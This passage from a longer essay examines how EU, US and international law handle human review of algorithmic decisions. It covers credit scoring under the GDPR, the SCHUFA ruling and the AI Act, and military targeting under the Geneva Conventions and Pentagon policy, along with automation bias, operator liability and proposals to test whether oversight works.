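Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a loan does. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, explains that this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never invokes it. A lender may still automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the applicant's explicit consent. Where the lender relies on the contract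 or on consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

A lender might try to avoid the rule on automated decisions by having software produce a score and a clerk sign the refusal. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, made that harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders. SCHUFA does not grant or refuse the loans itself, but the court held that producing a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's account that, in practice, an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal.

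In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as applying whenever the score was decisive, even if the person at the lender has real power to decide. A bank could therefore give its loan officers full authority to override scores and still legally be making automated decisions.

However, how often staff follow a score is a poor measure of whether they review it. In the earlier example, the loan officer who has an identity document overrides about 100 of 10,000 decisions and fixes 90 errors. An officer who overrode 100 decisions at random would also agree with the software 99% of the time, but would fix only about one error. A court could not distinguish the two officers by their rate of agreement alone and would need to know what evidence each one consulted.

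The judgment places a duty on the credit agency, which can do some good because an override at one lender leaves the agency's error in place for the next lender. If the score is itself the decision, the applicant can turn to the agency as well as the lender. That helps only if someone at the agency looks at the applicant's evidence, which Equifax's staff mostly did not do.

### What a refused applicant can demand

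Under the EU's new consumer credit directive (2023/2225), a borrower can ask for human intervention if the lender's assessment of them involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision was not solely automated. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, let the borrower respond, and review the assessment and the decision on request. The directive works through national laws, which must apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

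This right is close to what Rahwan's applicant needs, since the applicant can point out the wrong age. But it doesn't help people who don't use it, and the directive sets no standard for how many errors a review should catch.

US law has no equivalent general right to a human reviewer, but it does require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

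The reasons given for a credit refusal can help an applicant spot an input error that no one at the lender is looking for. Suppose a clerk enters two years at the current address instead of 20. The official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how it counted against the applicant. An applicant who has lived there for 20 years would find that odd and might call. But the notice does not have to state the recorded figure. It also lists only the main reasons, so a 39-year-old entered as 29 may lose just enough points to be refused without seeing age mentioned.

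### The duty to be aware of automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates the system and its supervision rather than the individual refusal. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to:

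- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities overlap with the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require. But the Act qualifies the list with "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no minimum catch rate or maximum false override rate.

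Lenders do not have to comply with these duties until 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit assessment, according to National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new date. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

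Some systems may be exempt for much longer. If a private lender puts a system into service before that date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid them indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Even once the duties apply, a regulator will find it hard to show that someone was not aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that awareness is a state of mind and that a single decision rarely proves bias. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. They suggest that experts could examine records such as decision times. An expert might see from a log that one loan officer confirmed a refusal in four seconds without opening the passport, but not why another officer opened the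 passport and still kept the typed age, which is the stronger form of automation bias.

The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the bank using the system controls many of the causes of that bias. A provider can improve the display, but it can't reduce a reviewer's quota of 100 files a day. The Act does require the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this duty should include making staff aware of automation bias, as far as the bank controls its causes. Their reading is plausible, but a bank could contest it because the text does not say so.

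Laux and Ruschemeier see a serious risk that a provider will only put a warning in the manual, and they argue that the Act should require measures that actually reduce the bias. Skitka's experiment supports their argument, because the students knew the aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong directives.

A warning about automation bias that does change behaviour can also make decisions worse. Suppose it makes the loan officer who has only the application form more suspicious, raising the catch rate from 60% to 70% and the false override rate from 1% to 2%. Over 10,000 decisions, 1% of them wrong, the officer fixes 70 errors and creates 198, compared with 60 and 99 before, so the bank ends up with 89 more wrong decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that providers have an incentive to design systems that encourage too many overrides, because the Act names automation bias but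 not algorithm aversion.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control. The Act does not require either person to have independent information, and the two-person rule does not apply to credit scoring.

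### Human judgement in the rules on weapons

None of these duties covers Rahwan's drone if an army uses it. The amended AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act justifies the military exclusion on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*).

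International law already contains a duty to override. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The protocol's duties are the same whether software or an analyst identified the target. But an operator who believes a wrong label may have no doubt, and the mistake may become apparent only after the strike.

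The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, so an army could exercise its judgement entirely before launch, even if nobody sees the target afterwards. The directive also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and displays they can readily understand. These requirements apply to weapons, so software that only recommends targets to a person can fall outside them.

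The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI more broadly, including decision support. It says states should train the people who use or approve such systems to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and training alone would not have got the 2019 note about the Minab school to the people who needed it.

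Governments have also been discussing autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under the 2025 draft text from those talks, which is not binding, states would reduce automation bias among operators and limit where, for how long and against what such weapons may operate. The limits may protect more civilians than the measures against bias, since they still work when an operator misses an error. The negotiators had a mandate to finish by the end of 2026, but they work by consensus, so a few governments can hold up an agreement.

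### Automation bias as a defence

Coco (2023) concludes in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that an operator who approves a strike on a civilian because the software was wrong has usually not committed a war crime under the Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC).

Coco imagines a drone that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle. In one version, the operator is in the loop and authorises the attack. In the other, the operator is on the loop and has a chance to stop the attack but does not. Under the ICC Statute, the crime of attacking civilians requires intent and knowledge. In both versions, an operator who believes the drone's classification does not know that the people in the car are civilians and does not intend to attack civilians. But an operator who notices the error and deliberately lets the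 attack continue could be guilty.

The operator's mistake has to be honest but does not have to be reasonable, although a court may doubt the honesty of a belief that no sensible person would hold. One scholar has suggested counting wilful blindness as knowledge, so that an operator who suspected the truth and avoided checking could not benefit from doing so. Coco replies that such an operator might still lack the intent to attack civilians.

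Other standards reach further:

| Standard | What a prosecutor has to show | An operator who believed a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge (ICC) | The operator knew the target was civilian and meant to attack it | Usually not guilty |
| Recklessness (the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia) | The operator saw that the target might be civilian and accepted the risk | Possibly guilty, if the operator had foreseen an error |
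| Negligence (possible in national law) | The operator took a risk that a reasonable person would not have taken | Possibly guilty, even if the operator never thought of an error |

The difference between knowledge, recklessness and negligence matters for someone who knows a system's error rate. An officer might hear that one name in ten on a target list is wrong, then approve a name without checking it. A 10% chance of error falls far short of knowledge, which an ICC chamber has described as close to certainty. Under the recklessness standard, a prosecutor could argue that the officer foresaw the error and accepted it. An officer who had never heard the error rate would be harder to convict, so that standard gives officers a reason not to ask. A negligence standard removes much of the advantage of not knowing, because a court can consider what the officer should have known.

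When the operator cannot be convicted, prosecuting the commander instead is also difficult. Commanders can be responsible for crimes their subordinates commit, but if the operator lacked the required state of mind, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Some scholars would drop that requirement, but Coco finds no support for their view in practice or case law so far.

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider punishing negligence, or even imposing liability without requiring a guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. This might make operators more careful. Coco cites early experiments in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias, but notes that the conclusion is disputed. No experiment has tested whether the threat of prison reduces automation bias.

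### Blame without power

Rahwan's accountable person was meant to create trust and limit mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that making one person accountable can instead protect the people who designed and bought the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and the public then looks less closely at the system.

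This is compatible with Coco's analysis, in which the operator usually escapes conviction, because criminal courts are only one source of blame. An employer can dismiss a loan officer, and an army can end an operator's career, without proving intent. The recommended reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown is an example.

Blaming a powerless operator fails on both of Rahwan's grounds. Punishing someone who could not have recognised the error gives the next operator no useful incentive, though it might lead them to reject more outputs indiscriminately. It also gives the public a false reason for trust. The people who most influence the number of errors may be far from the machine, such as the commander who sets a threshold or the manager who sets a quota.

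An organisation can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. A state is generally responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, and a bank is responsible for its own lending decisions. Holding the organisation to account avoids having to find out what one operator was thinking, and the organisation can change the data, the software and the workload. Individual responsibility is still needed, because an organisation may treat compensation as a running cost.

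One reply to Elish from defenders of human review is Coco's, which would keep people accountable for errors they had the tools to prevent. On that view, a supervisor who lacks the power to prevent errors should be given it. A loan officer, for example, should have the passport and the authority to act on it. This is a good answer for credit, but a weaker one for a drone operator on the loop who has a second to act, because changing the operator's job description would not provide more time.

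Another defence is that people do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists other possible roles, including treating the affected person with dignity, giving reasons for a decision and slowing a process down. A refused applicant may reasonably want to talk to someone even if that person rarely changes the result, and the conversation can bring in a fact the system lacks. These reasons support giving applicants a right to a hearing, but they don't show that an officer who silently confirms 300 scores a day makes the scores safer.

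A third reply is that weak supervision is better than none. This can be false when the system is accurate, because overrides can then introduce more errors than they correct. The reply is more persuasive where the supervisor has independent information, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did.

### Proof before reliance

Ben Green, who ran the loan experiment with Chen, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies also lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. He proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before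 the agency was allowed to go ahead.

Under Green's proposal, an organisation would have to show beforehand that its officers catch errors under the conditions in which they work. A regulator would no longer need to prove that a particular officer was biased, a burden that makes Article 14 hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier come close to this when they describe testing each oversight scheme for automation bias as a possible gold standard, though they expect little willingness to make every provider of a high-risk system pay for it. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest that the Act's technical standards include a checklist, which psychologists would keep up to date.

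Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, is more pessimistic. Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to override the system, but an outsider can see only procedures, such as who was assigned and what training they had. Supervisors' ability to override also declines when the system works well. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes that providers promise to pay if their oversight fails, and analyses how large a payment the courts would enforce.

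An outsider can measure more than Bauer acknowledges, at least in a bank. A regulator could use the test suggested earlier for wrong birth years, mixing altered applications with correct ones, and count how many of each the officers override. With 1,000 correct files, a false override rate of 1% would produce about ten false overrides, and a rate of 0.1% would produce about one. The regulator could then use those counts and an estimate of how often the real system is wrong to determine whether the officers remove more errors than they add. The regulator would have to repeat the test because skills decline, and the officers would have to do it at their usual pace with their usual documents.

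If the officers failed, the bank could give them better evidence, send them fewer files or stop using the system. In the EU, the bank could remove the officers only under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, and refused applicants would still need someone to correct a wrong age.

Green wrote about government algorithms in general, and the idea is harder to apply to weapons. An army can test crews on recorded footage in which it later established who was a civilian. It can vary how much time they have and count both the civilians they fail to recognize and the targets they lose. The test will leave out fear and the enemy's attempts to deceive the software, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a good result at a bank. A bad result would be more informative, because if crews cannot tell civilians from fighters in a calm test, the army has no basis for relying on them to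 do it in battle. It would then have to protect civilians by limiting where it uses the drone.
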